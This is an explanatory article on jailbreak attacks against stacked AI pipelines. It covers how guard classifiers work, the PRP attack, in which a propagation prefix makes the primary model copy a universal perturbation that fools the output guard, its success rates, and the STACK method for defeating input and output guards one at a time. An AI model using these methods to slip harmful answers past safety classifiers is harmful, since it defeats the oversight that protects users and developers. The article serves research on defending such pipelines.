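# Adversarial attacks that pass through a language model to the model that judges it

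## What is a stacked AI system, and why does an ordinary jailbreak fail against it?

In a stacked AI system, one language model, the primary model, answers the user, and a second model checks what the primary model reads or writes. Any model that evaluates another model's input or output is called a judging model, or judge. A judge whose verdict decides whether content goes through is called a guard. The primary model and its guards together make up a pipeline.

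Developers add guards because safety training leaves gaps. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. A guard can still withhold that answer after a jailbreak has worked on the primary model. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a paper that breaks such pipelines one component at a time, reports that in 2025 Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4 behind a pipeline of this kind and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5. The paper's open test pipeline resembles Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a proprietary set of guards.

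An attacker who uses such a system has one text box. Whatever changes the guard's verdict has to start there.

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot for readers of detective novels, and the chatbot must not reveal the murderer. The library has trained the primary model to decline questions about the murderer's identity and has added a guard that looks for spoilers. The stakes are low, but the system has the same parts in the same order as one that withholds instructions for weapons.

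### Where a guard can stand

The library could put its guard in front of the primary model as an input classifier, which reads only the user's prompt. The guard would then block "Who killed the vicar?" without the primary model having to generate an answer. The drawback is that the guard has to predict, from the question alone, how the primary model would respond.

Whether a prompt is harmful is a poor guide to whether the answer will be. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. They used another language model, which they checked against two human annotators, to label whether each answer complied with a malicious request. The prompt and answer labels agreed for only 50.46% of some 42,000 pairs. That figure probably overstates the gap, since two of the four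 prompt collections use "malicious" to mean prompt injection (text meant to override a system's instructions) rather than harmful requests. Without relying on the prompt labels, they also found that 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one model, but only 18 of those drew one from all seven. So an input classifier that has no information about the primary model has to block many requests that the model would have handled safely. Every guard involves a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, which is the blocking of harmless requests or answers.

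An output classifier is a guard placed after the primary model that reads only the model's answer. It no longer has to predict what the model will say, but it may lack context. For example, "It was the doctor" is a spoiler in reply to one question and small talk in reply to another. An exchange classifier can tell these cases apart because it reads both the prompt and the answer. Mishra and colleagues tested an open guard called WildGuard with the prompt alone and with the answer added. With the prompt alone, it ranked harmful exchanges about as well as guessing would, scoring 0.041 on a scale where guessing scores roughly 0.036 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With the answer added, it scored 0.615.

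An exchange classifier can judge an answer before it is finished. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the primary model writes it. The guard marks the answer unsafe if one token gets a very high score or two in a row get a somewhat lower one, and later tokens can't reverse that verdict. Other guards work at several positions and check for different things at each. The models in *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) check both prompts and answers for violence or profanity, but they check only prompts for jailbreaking.

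Guards are one of several kinds of defence. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) lists six stages at which a developer can intervene, from cleaning the training data to revising the finished answer. Only two of them are guards. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, also covers methods for monitoring the primary model's internal activity while it generates text.

### What the guard computes

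Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2024), in *PRP*, whose attack makes the primary model repeat a text that disables the guard, define a guarded system as a function of the prompt:

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} f(p) & \text{if } f_G(f(p)) = 0 \\ \bot & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the user's prompt, $f$ is the primary model, and $f(p)$ is its answer. The guard $f_G$ returns 1 for text it classes as harmful and 0 otherwise, and $\bot$ is a fixed refusal, such as "I can't discuss the ending." This kind of guard never edits the answer, so the user receives either $f(p)$ or the refusal.

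The formula describes an output classifier. For an input classifier, the condition becomes $f_G(p) = 0$, and for an exchange classifier, $f_G(p, f(p)) = 0$. If a pipeline has guards on both the input and the output, as in the version that McKenzie and colleagues formalise, the answer reaches the user only if every guard returns 0.

A language model produces text, so it needs some conversion before it can return a 0 or a 1. The usual trick relies on the fact that a language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token. The developer places the text to be checked inside a template that asks whether it is harmful and demands "Yes" or "No", and then compares the probabilities of those two words:

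$$f_G(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P(\text{No} \mid x) > P(\text{Yes} \mid x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the library's guard reads "It was the doctor, who had switched the medicine" and assigns a probability of 0.93 to "Yes" and 0.06 to "No". The reader then gets the refusal. Mangaokar and colleagues assume that all other words have negligible probability, because the template calls for one of these two.

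Only some guards compare the two probabilities directly. *DARWIN* (2026) compares six guards and lists Google's ShieldGemma as one that does. For Meta's Llama Guard 3 and most of the others, a program extracts the verdict from a label the model writes. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the written label still comes from next-token probabilities.

Developers can also turn the two probabilities into a score between 0 and 1 and choose their own cut-off. Choosing the more probable word is equivalent to a cut-off of one half. McKenzie and colleagues used much lower cut-offs in their strongest pipeline, about 0.047 for the input classifier and 0.011 for the output classifier, because they allowed the pipeline to refuse 15% of harmless requests. They held every pipeline to that rate to compare the guards fairly. Such a high rate favours the defender, and they note that it is impractical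 for most real uses.

A guard is a special case of a language model used as a judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) defines a judge as a function $R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$, where $X_n$ is the set of items under evaluation, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, examples), $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $R$ is the result. A judge can pick the better of two items or rank a larger set, while a guard labels a single item. In every case, the judge reads the developer's instructions and the text under evaluation as a single input, and part of that text may come from an attacker.

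### Universal perturbations, access and success rates

Attacks on classifiers are older than guards. A universal perturbation is one fixed piece of text that changes a model's verdict on many different inputs when someone adds it to them. Researchers first studied the idea in image recognition, and three groups brought it to text classifiers in 2019, as *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) recounts. One of the three, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote the attacker's aim as

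$$\arg\min_{t} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ \mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)) \right]$$

The attacker searches for the added text $t$ that, averaged over inputs $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{T}$, brings the output of the classifier $f$ closest to the attacker's target label $\tilde{y}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from that label.

Their plainest example is a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Putting one word in front of every review cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Three words cut it to 29.1%, and ten to 13%. The researchers had barred words with an obvious emotional charge, so the effect did not come from inserting "terrible" into a friendly review. A "universal" attack can be useful to an attacker without working on every input, and the three-word one still left 29.1% of positive reviews correctly classified.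 A guard is also a text classifier with two labels, so an attacker would naturally look for text that makes it label everything "harmless".

How an attacker searches depends on their access to the guard. With white-box access, the attacker has the guard's weights and can calculate which changes to the text would move the verdict most. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and observe the results. With no access, the attacker can neither see the weights nor query the guard. Papers define black-box access differently. Mangaokar and colleagues let the attacker see the guard's output probabilities, while McKenzie and colleagues let the attacker see only whether the guard accepted or rejected the text. McKenzie and colleagues also ask whether the attacker can tell which component blocked a request, which is separate from having access to any one component.

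An attacker without access to the target model must build the attack against another model and hope that it also works on the target. An attack that does so is said to transfer.

Studies usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which it obtains what the study counts as a harmful answer. Studies count successes differently, and the number of attempts alone can affect the rate more than all other factors. Luo and Han sent 100 malicious requests, without any jailbreak, to Vicuna, an older open chat model, and counted a request as successful if any attempt got a harmful answer. The rate was 58% with 5 attempts, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80.

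### Why the guard catches an ordinary jailbreak

A reader might get round the library's primary model by claiming to be the novel's translator. The model then names the doctor, but the library built its guard to detect exactly that answer, so the reader still receives a refusal. In the notation above, a jailbreak $p_0$ succeeds against the primary model when $f(p_0)$ is harmful, and a competent guard then returns $f_G(f(p_0)) = 1$. A more effective jailbreak produces an answer that belongs more clearly in the class the guard blocks.

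McKenzie and colleagues trace this for a single harmful request. The primary model refused the unmodified request, and the output classifier scored that refusal at 0.0007. After a standard jailbreak, the primary model complied, and the classifier scored its response at 0.9964, far above the cut-off of 0.011.

Mangaokar and colleagues measured the effect over many requests using two existing jailbreak methods. GCG searches for a suffix that makes a model comply, and PAP rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal. To simulate a perfect jailbreak, they also tried primary models with so little safety training that a plain request worked. All the primary models in the table are open chat models.

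| Primary model and attack | No guard | Llama2-70B as guard | Vicuna-33B as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, plain request | 99% | 8% | 12% |
| Vicuna-33B, GCG | 90% | 16% | 14% |
| Guanaco-13B, GCG | 88% | 21% | 14% |
| Vicuna-33B, PAP | 88% | 64% | 52% |
| Llama2-70B, PAP | 66% | 56% | 44% |

The guard works against the attacks in the first three rows. PAP holds up much better, but a stronger guard stops it too. With GPT-3.5 as the guard, PAP's success rate against Llama2-70B fell from 66% to 0%. These rates count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so they are all likely to be too high.

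Mangaokar and colleagues explain why the gradient version of the GCG search fails when the guard is included. The guard needs the complete answer, which the primary model writes by choosing one token after another. Each choice is discrete, so no gradient runs back from the guard's verdict to the prompt.

Some guards fail to stop ordinary jailbreaks. McKenzie and colleagues ran PAP, with 40 rephrasings per request, on requests about weapons that have no innocent reading. It succeeded on 99% of them without guards, on 77% with Llama Guard 3 on both input and output, and on 84% with the newer Llama Guard 4. It succeeded on none against Gemma 2, a general chat model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard, with a few worked examples. On a broader set of harmful requests, many of which could also serve a legitimate purpose, PAP got past the Gemma 2 guard on 12%. The researchers suspect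 that persuasion exploits this double use by making both the request and the answer look legitimate. The argument about $f_G(f(p_0)) = 1$ therefore holds only to the extent that the guard recognises harmful text that nobody has tampered with, and many open guards do not do this reliably.

### Three routes to the judge

An attacker facing a competent guard needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attack has to make both the primary model give a harmful answer and the guard output a 0. The published attacks reach the guard in three ways.

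One way is repetition, in which the attacker's prompt leads the primary model to copy a chosen text into its answer, where the guard reads it. In the library, a reader who has found that the spoiler guard passes any reply beginning with a certain odd phrase would ask the bot to begin every reply with it. PRP uses this method, which works even on an output classifier that never sees the prompt.

The judge may also read the prompt directly, which lets the attacker address it without help from the primary model. Input classifiers read the prompt, and exchange classifiers read both the prompt and the answer. McKenzie and colleagues left exchange classifiers out of their pipeline because a text that got past the input classifier might also get past the exchange classifier. The prompt can sway even a verdict about the answer. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*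 (2024) reports an experiment in which guards of the Llama Guard family judged answers that consisted of a single blank space. The guards were more likely to call the blank unsafe when it followed an unsafe prompt. This effect worked against the attacker, and the experiment does not show that a prompt can push a verdict towards "safe" as easily.

The remaining possibility is that the two models share a weakness, so the same text misleads both. If the library saved money by using one chat model for both jobs, with a different template for each, a phrase that confused it in one job might well confuse it in the other. Wallace and colleagues found something close to this in models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They chose single words for their effect on two such models, then tried them on a third that represented words differently. On pairs where the second sentence did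 follow from the first, each of the five strongest words cut the third model's accuracy from about 91% to roughly 1% or less. The words matched known quirks in the data used to train all three models.

Those three classifiers had the same task, however, while a primary model and its guard have different ones. The closest case in a pipeline is DualBreach, an attack by Huang and colleagues that, according to McKenzie and colleagues, optimises one prompt against the guard and the primary model together. A prompt that works against both doesn't prove that they share a flaw, because the search targeted both from the start. A shared weakness would let the attacker find one text instead of two, but that text would still have to reach the guard in the prompt or the answer.

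## How does a perturbation travel through the primary model to the guard?

In the PRP attack, the attacker first finds a universal perturbation that makes the guard return "harmless" for whatever follows it. The attacker then gets the primary model to copy that perturbation to the start of its answer, so that it reaches the guard.

Mangaokar and colleagues presented PRP at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested it on models available in February of that year, so its success rates are not reliable estimates for the guards that companies use now. The attack's logic is less dated because it depends on two general properties of language models.

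### The two prefixes

The attack starts from a prompt $p_0$ that the pipeline blocks, so $g(p_0) = \bot$. This prompt already contains a jailbreak that works on the primary model, and only the guard stands in the way. The attacker wants an altered prompt $p'$ for which

$$g(p') = f(p_0)$$

The attack aims to get the user the answer that the guard would otherwise withhold. Mangaokar and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the primary model's unguarded answers, because an attacker who could would have no reason to fool the guard.

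The first ingredient is what they call a universal adversarial prefix. It is a string $\Delta$ that satisfies

$$f_G(\Delta \cdot r) = 0 \quad \text{for every text } r$$

where the dot means that one string follows directly after another. With $\Delta$ in front, the guard passes everything. This is a universal perturbation in a fixed position, and "the perturbation" below always means this string.

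The second ingredient, the propagation prefix, goes into the user's prompt. For a chosen string $\delta$, it is a text $p_{\to\delta}$ that satisfies

$$f(p_{\to\delta} \cdot p) = \delta \cdot f(p) \quad \text{for every prompt } p$$

The primary model then gives the answer it would have given anyway, with $\delta$ in front.

In the library example, the perturbation might be "marmalade quartet", an odd phrase that gets a reply past the spoiler guard. The propagation prefix is the wording that gets the chatbot to open its replies with that phrase. The guard then reads "Marmalade quartet. It was the doctor" and returns 0.

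The proof that the two ingredients solve the attack problem takes one line. Put the propagation prefix for $\Delta$ in front of the blocked prompt and apply the two definitions in turn:

$$f_G\big(f(p_{\to\Delta} \cdot p_0)\big) = f_G\big(\Delta \cdot f(p_0)\big) = 0$$

The guard returns 0, so the pipeline releases the primary model's answer, $\Delta \cdot f(p_0)$. This doesn't strictly solve the problem as stated, because the user receives the withheld answer with a junk string in front of it, but an attacker can ignore that string.

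The proof shows what an attacker should look for, but not that either string exists. Read literally, the definitions require the perturbation to work on every possible text and the propagation prefix to leave the rest of every answer unchanged. Mangaokar and colleagues say that their procedures only approximate both. Only experiments can therefore show how well the attack works, and in practice the propagation prefix departs from its definition in a way that helps the attacker.

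### Why the attack splits the search in two

Gradients can't guide a direct search for a prompt $p'$ that changes the guard's verdict, because the primary model's discrete token choices lie between the prompt and the verdict.

An attacker could try random changes to the prompt instead of using gradients. Each try would require a full answer from the primary model, and an attacker who can only query the pipeline would mostly get back the same fixed refusal, which gives almost no information about whether the last change helped.

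PRP avoids the problem by leaving the primary model out of the search for the perturbation. The attacker collects a sample of harmful answers in advance, from any model that will write them. These answers stay fixed. The attacker only varies the string in front of them and checks how the guard responds, looking for

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{r} \left[ P_G(\text{No} \mid \delta \cdot r) \right]$$

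Here $P_G(\text{No} \mid \delta \cdot r)$ is the probability that the guard's language model assigns to "No" when asked whether the text $\delta \cdot r$ is harmful, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sampled answers $r$. Wallace and colleagues used nearly the same objective against their film-review classifiers, except that they lowered a loss instead of raising a probability. A white-box attacker now knows the guard's whole input before the guard runs, so they can compute how each token in $\delta$ affects the verdict.

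The search improves the string one token at a time. It tries replacements and keeps the version with the highest average. A white-box attacker uses gradients to pick promising replacements, and a black-box attacker picks them at random and compares the probabilities the guard returns.

A high average probability of "No" does not guarantee that every answer gets past the guard. Suppose the sample holds three answers, and one candidate string gives "No" probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35, while another gives 0.6 each time. The first has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.6, but the guard would still block the third answer. The second gets all three through. Mangaokar and colleagues choose between candidates by the average but count the search as finished only when "No" has a probability above one half for every answer in the sample.

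The search involves only the guard, so the attacker can run it once and reuse the result with any primary model and any harmful request. For Llama2-70B, the largest guard in the study, the search took up to 70 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. The jailbreak in $p_0$ does not come from this search, so the attacker can replace it with a better one without searching again.

The propagation prefix requires no search. Mangaokar and colleagues build it from a few example prompts and answers, placing $\delta$ at the start of every answer. This doesn't require access to the primary model, because the examples can come from any other model.

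### Why a model repeats a string it has seen

Worked examples have this effect because of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning a mapping. The prompt contains pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)$ followed by a new input, and the model produces an output that fits the pattern of the pairs. If every $y_i$ begins with "marmalade quartet", an output that fits the pattern begins with it too.

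That accounts for the behaviour but not for what happens inside the model, which research on induction heads may partly explain. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If the text contains "marmalade quartet" and the model has just written "marmalade" again, the head makes "quartet" more likely.

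A perturbation is harder to copy than an ordinary phrase because the search that produces it doesn't select for meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models copy text in two ways. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, which works even for nonsense. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, so they can't copy nonsense, but they also contribute to tasks such as translation.

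To find the heads that do each job, they gave a model a random sequence of tokens twice and took the output of a single head near the end of the repetition. They inserted that output into a second run, where they had replaced the first copy of the sequence with different tokens, leaving nothing to copy. If the inserted output raised the probability of the correct next token, the head was carrying that token. They found the concept heads with a similar test on real multi-token names, measuring whether each head raised the probability of a token further ahead. The two rankings of heads had little overlap.

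They then disabled the top-ranked heads of each kind and asked the model to continue lists of ten items. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the token heads destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense, but it could still copy English words through their meaning. Disabling the concept heads damaged translation but left nonsense copying intact. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results of disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

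With 32 token induction heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated word for word. PRP requires the primary model to reproduce the perturbation's tokens in order, because a perturbation can't be paraphrased. Evidence from Feucht and colleagues suggests that models use token induction heads for this kind of copying.

The same mechanism could explain why the model starts the string in the right place. In each worked example, the tokens that mark the start of an answer come directly before the first token of $\delta$. When the model reaches the start of its own answer, a token induction head would find those earlier places and promote that first token, then the second, and so on. This is an inference from the two lines of work, because Feucht and colleagues studied copying in general and didn't test propagation prefixes.

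The ability to copy unfamiliar strings is too useful for developers to train away lightly, because a model without it couldn't repeat a serial number or a line of code. Mangaokar and colleagues also expect propagation to work in longer chains of models, though they didn't test this. Their example is a perturbation that passes between several medical models and causes a wrong diagnosis.

### Three things have to succeed together

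For a single request, the jailbreak has to make the primary model comply, the model has to repeat the perturbation, and the perturbation has to make the guard return 0. Suppose that these happen with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85. If they are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.612$$

Three components that each look reliable therefore give an attack that fails on almost four requests in ten. Because their success rates multiply, no component can make up for one that always fails, so even a perfect perturbation achieves nothing if the jailbreak never works.

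Treating the three steps as independent is only an approximation. The exact success rate is the probability that the model complies, times the probability that it repeats the perturbation given that it complies, times the probability that the guard is deceived given both. These conditional probabilities can differ from the overall ones. A model that refuses will often open with an apology instead of the perturbation, so refusal and failure to repeat tend to occur on the same requests. That overlap helps the attacker because fewer requests are lost in total. However, the most explicit answers may be the hardest to get past the guard, which would put the failures on different requests. With the same three overall probabilities, the attack could succeed anywhere from 55% of the time, if the failures never overlap, to 80%, if they overlap as much as possible.

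A longer perturbation has more influence on the guard, but it also gives the primary model more chances to make a copying mistake. Suppose the model copies each token correctly 99% of the time. It then reproduces a string of 5 tokens perfectly in 95% of answers, one of 20 tokens in 82%, and one of 80 tokens in 45%. If perfect copies of those strings fool the guard 50%, 85% and 97% of the time, both steps succeed in 48%, 70% and 43% of answers, so the 20-token string is the most effective of the three.

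Mangaokar and colleagues measured this trade-off for lengths from 5 to 80 tokens. To estimate repetition, they took 100 random strings of each length and checked how often Mistral-7B repeated them across ten harmful prompts. To estimate deception, they computed a perturbation of each length and placed it by hand in front of Mistral-7B's answers to 100 harmful prompts, with Vicuna-33B as the guard. Longer strings deceived the guard more often but were repeated less reliably. The best compromise was around 15 to 20 tokens, and they used 20 in the main experiments.

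That range applies to one primary model and one guard. A primary model that copies more accurately would allow longer strings, which could make this attack stronger. The repetition estimate also comes from random strings, while the attack depends on the model copying the particular string the search found, which could be easier or harder to copy than a random one.

### What the experiments found

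In most experiments, Mangaokar and colleagues used 100 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. For the persuasion attack PAP, they used the prompts from the paper that introduced it, so the GCG and PAP rows in the table below are only roughly comparable.

The "original" columns show the existing jailbreak alone, and the PRP columns show it with a propagation prefix in front. "White-box" and "black-box" describe the attacker's access to the guard.

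| Primary model and jailbreak | No guard, original | Llama2-70B guard, original | Llama2-70B guard, PRP white-box | Llama2-70B guard, PRP black-box | Vicuna-33B guard, original | Vicuna-33B guard, PRP white-box | Vicuna-33B guard, PRP black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B, GCG | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama2-70B, PAP | 66% | 56% | 74% | 74% | 44% | 76% | 74% |
| Vicuna-33B, GCG | 90% | 16% | 80% | 79% | 14% | 61% | 73% |
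| Vicuna-33B, PAP | 88% | 64% | 92% | 86% | 52% | 84% | 90% |
| Guanaco-13B, GCG | 88% | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14% | 83% | 91% |
| Guanaco-13B, PAP | 84% | 50% | 88% | 80% | 33% | 70% | 74% |

The largest gain came with Guanaco-13B as the primary model and Vicuna-33B as the guard, where black-box PRP raised GCG's success rate from 14% to 91%. In the same pipeline, PAP's success rate rose from 33% to 74%. PAP generally had less room to improve because the guard already let more of its answers through without PRP.

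Llama2-70B with GCG is the exception, with a success rate of only 1% to 2% when PRP is added. GCG had a success rate of 0% on this model even without a guard, so there were almost no harmful responses for PRP to get past one. GCG normally needs the weights of the model it attacks, which the attacker in this study doesn't have. Mangaokar and colleagues therefore built the GCG suffixes on smaller Vicuna and Guanaco models and relied on transfer. The suffixes transferred well to larger models from the same two families but failed on Llama2-70B. With PAP, which succeeded on 66% of requests to the unguarded Llama2-70B, PRP easily got past both guards. The low GCG figures therefore reflect the strength of Llama2-70B's own safety training against those particular suffixes and are little evidence of how well the guards work.

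Mangaokar and colleagues conclude that gradients add no particular value, since a random search does about as well. The overall rates support this, but the results differ by guard. The black-box perturbation did better in five of the six rows against Vicuna-33B, while the white-box one did better in five of six against Llama2-70B and tied in the other. If the attacker uses one perturbation per guard and level of access, a lucky or unlucky search affects every row in its column, which would produce a pattern like this. The black-box search also compared more candidates at each step, which partly made up for its lack of gradients. The safest reading is that hiding a guard's weights gave little protection as long as the attacker could still see its probabilities.

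Primary models with little safety training make it possible to test the guard separately, because the attack doesn't need a jailbreak. When Llama2-70B guarded Mistral-7B, PRP raised the success rate of plain requests from 8% to 98% with white-box access and to 89% with black-box access.

The same experiment included the original Llama Guard, which Meta trained specifically for moderation. Its template is much longer than the one for the general chat models, with a list of unsafe content categories and an instruction to reply "safe" or "unsafe" instead of "Yes" or "No". In this study, Llama Guard read only the primary model's answer.

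| Primary model | No guard, plain request | Llama Guard, plain request | Llama Guard, PRP white-box | Llama Guard, PRP black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 48% | 91% | 93% |
| WizardLM-7B-Uncensored | 57% | 27% | 82% | 86% |
| WizardLM-Falcon-7B-Uncensored | 79% | 42% | 91% | 89% |

PRP therefore isn't limited to one template or one pair of answer words. Llama Guard was also the weakest of the three guards without an attack, missing almost half of the requests that Mistral-7B answered. About half of the final 93% success rate against Llama Guard was possible without PRP, while PRP accounts for nearly all of the 98% against Llama2-70B.

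A smaller experiment, with Vicuna-33B as the primary model, replaced the guard with a RoBERTa-based classifier, which labels text but can't generate it. This guard blocked persuasion attacks much better than the large chat models did. PAP's success rate was 22%, compared with 64% against the Llama2-70B guard. Black-box PRP raised PAP's success rate to 92% and GCG's from 13% to 61%.

### Did the guards add any safety?

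Mangaokar and colleagues conclude from these results that the guard adds little safety. They compare each original jailbreak on an unguarded model with its PRP version on a guarded one, and they write that the PRP version's success rate is at least as high in all cases.

The paper's own figures don't support "all cases", since only 13 of the 24 PRP results in the first table above reach or exceed the unguarded rate. Four of those 13 are the Llama2-70B results with GCG, where PRP succeeded on 1% or 2% of requests and the unguarded rate was 0%. The largest shortfall is with Vicuna-33B as both primary model and guard, where GCG succeeded on 90% of requests without the guard and white-box PRP on 61% with it. Some of the smaller gaps could be noise, since with 100 prompts a true rate of 80% has a standard error of about four points, but a 29-point drop is too large for that.

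The comparison also has a flaw that favours their conclusion. A guard can only withhold answers, so adding one can't raise the success rate of a given prompt. Yet with Llama2-70B as the primary model, PAP succeeded on 66% of requests without a guard, and its PRP version succeeded on 76% with the Vicuna-33B guard. Fooling the guard can't account for the extra ten points, so the PRP prompt must have been better at getting answers that counted as harmful from the primary model.

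The effect is larger for WizardLM-7B-Uncensored. Plain requests succeeded on 57% of prompts without a guard, and black-box PRP succeeded on 91% with the Vicuna-33B guard. At least 34 percentage points of that 91% cannot be explained by deceiving the guard.

Mangaokar and colleagues attribute the excess to the worked examples in the propagation prefix, which "warm up" the primary model to answer harmful requests. The definition of a propagation prefix fails in practice here, because the prefix changes the rest of the answer as well as its opening. Some of their worked examples used harmful prompts from AdvBench and others used harmless ones. The published rates don't separate the two, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect depends on harmful examples.

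Wei and colleagues offer a simple theory of why examples might have this effect. They treat a model's output as a mixture of a harmful and a safe distribution:

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1 - \lambda) P_S$$

Safety training makes $\lambda$ small without bringing it to zero. Examples in the prompt work as evidence about which of the two distributions the conversation comes from. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within $\epsilon$ of the safe distribution, it is enough to include $k$ examples of refusals, where

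$$k \geq \frac{1}{c} \left( \ln 2 + \ln \frac{1}{1 - \lambda} + \ln \frac{1}{\epsilon} \right)$$

and $c$ measures how easily a single answer tells the two distributions apart. For harmful examples pulling the other way, $\lambda$ takes the place of $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $c = 1$, four refusals are enough in one direction and nine harmful answers in the other. Safety training raises the number of harmful examples needed, but only with the logarithm of $1/\lambda$.

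The theory assumes that neither distribution changes with the context, which is unlikely to be exactly true of a real model. Wei and colleagues still found the predicted protective effect in practice, where adding refusals to the prompt cut the success rate of transferred GCG suffixes against Llama-2 from 21% to 0%. In PRP, the examples help the attacker, though the 1% to 2% result for GCG on Llama2-70B suggests that they achieve little on a well-trained model without a working jailbreak.

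A fair test of the guard would run the same PRP prompt with and without it. Suppose the PRP version of PAP would have succeeded on 95% of requests to an unguarded Llama2-70B. Then the guard, which let through 76%, would have stopped one in five harmful answers. Comparing 76% with the original 66% instead makes the guard appear to increase the attack's success rate.

The success criterion is also loose, because it counts any answer that contains no phrase from a list of refusals. *SoK* instead defines a successful jailbreak using a judge that compares the answer with the harmful goal. The phrase list could overcount PRP's successes in particular, because an answer that copies the perturbation and then drifts into irrelevant text would count as a success.

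Mangaokar and colleagues checked this by hand in one pipeline, with Vicuna-33B as the primary model and Llama2-70B as the guard. Two of them independently read the answers to 100 attacks and judged whether each was both harmful and relevant. They agreed with the phrase list on 90% and 89% of the answers, and with each other on 97%. If every disagreement was an answer that the list wrongly counted as a success, the true success rate in that pipeline would be about ten points lower than the list's count. Most of the rise from PRP would remain after a correction of that size. But the correction would be as large as the ten-point margin by which PRP on the guarded Llama2-70B beat PAP on the unguarded one, so that margin is weak evidence about either the guard or the worked examples.

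The evidence supports the narrower claim that the guards of early 2024 stopped most GCG attacks by people who had not planned for a guard, but far fewer attacks by people who had planned for one and could query it. A separate experiment tested PRP against guards that the attacker could not query, and McKenzie and colleagues later tested whether a second guard on the input hinders PRP.

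## Does a second guard on the input stop the attack?

PRP only has to deceive a guard that reads the answer. In its experiments nothing but the primary model read the prompt, so the prompt could look as strange as the attacker liked. McKenzie and colleagues object that an input classifier could easily defeat PRP by blocking such a suspicious prompt, which contains a harmful request, a set of worked examples and a junk string. With guards on both sides, the pipeline releases an answer to a prompt $p'$ only if

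$$f_{\text{in}}(p') = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\text{out}}(f(p')) = 0$$

and PRP takes care of the second condition only.

In *DualBreach*, Huang, Xiu and colleagues (2025) tested PRP behind an input classifier, Llama Guard 3, using 100 requests from each of three collections: AdvBench, HarmBench and DNA. With all four primary models, PRP failed on every AdvBench and HarmBench request, but it succeeded on 36% to 50% of the DNA requests. Llama Guard 3 also blocked nearly all of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests when they carried no attack, so we can't tell from PRP's failures there whether its own text led the guard to block the prompt.

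In another experiment, they had a language model rewrite each request to look harmless, then tried the disguised requests with and without PRP. The table shows the share of prompts that Llama Guard 3 let through.

| Prompt | AdvBench | HarmBench | DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1% | 3% | 57% |
| Plain request with PRP | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Disguised request | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| Disguised request with PRP | 10% | 70% | 96% |

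PRP's text did make the disguised requests easier to detect, but the size of the effect ranged from 87 percentage points on AdvBench to 4 on DNA. The effect was more consistent with Nvidia's NeMo guard, which let through at least 97% of the disguised requests in each collection without PRP and at most 42% with it. However, the two groups may not have run quite the same attack, because Huang and colleagues describe PRP as putting a universal prefix on the request, whereas Mangaokar and colleagues put the perturbation at the front of the answer.

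The objection is therefore mostly right about PRP as published, but it is less reassuring about attackers in general, because an attacker who expects an input guard can look for a second perturbation that works on that guard.

### Defeating one layer at a time

STACK, short for "staged attack", does this. McKenzie and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, build the prompt from three parts. In the notation used for PRP,

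$$p' = \Delta_{\text{in}} \cdot p_{\to \Delta_{\text{out}}} \cdot p_0$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ is a universal perturbation for the input classifier, $p_{\to \Delta_{\text{out}}}$ gets the primary model to repeat a universal perturbation for the output classifier, and $p_0$ is the harmful request, reworded so that the primary model complies. The last two parts are essentially PRP. The first part has to keep the input classifier from flagging anything that follows it, including the odd request to repeat a string.

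The reason for finding the parts separately is arithmetic. Suppose that a random candidate text gets past any one of three layers once in 100 tries. An attacker who has to defeat all three at once, and who learns only whether the whole attempt worked, needs about $100^3$, or a million, tries. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time needs about 300. Layers multiply the attacker's work only while they hide each other's verdicts. (The calculation assumes that each part keeps working when the others join it, which turns out to be only partly true.)

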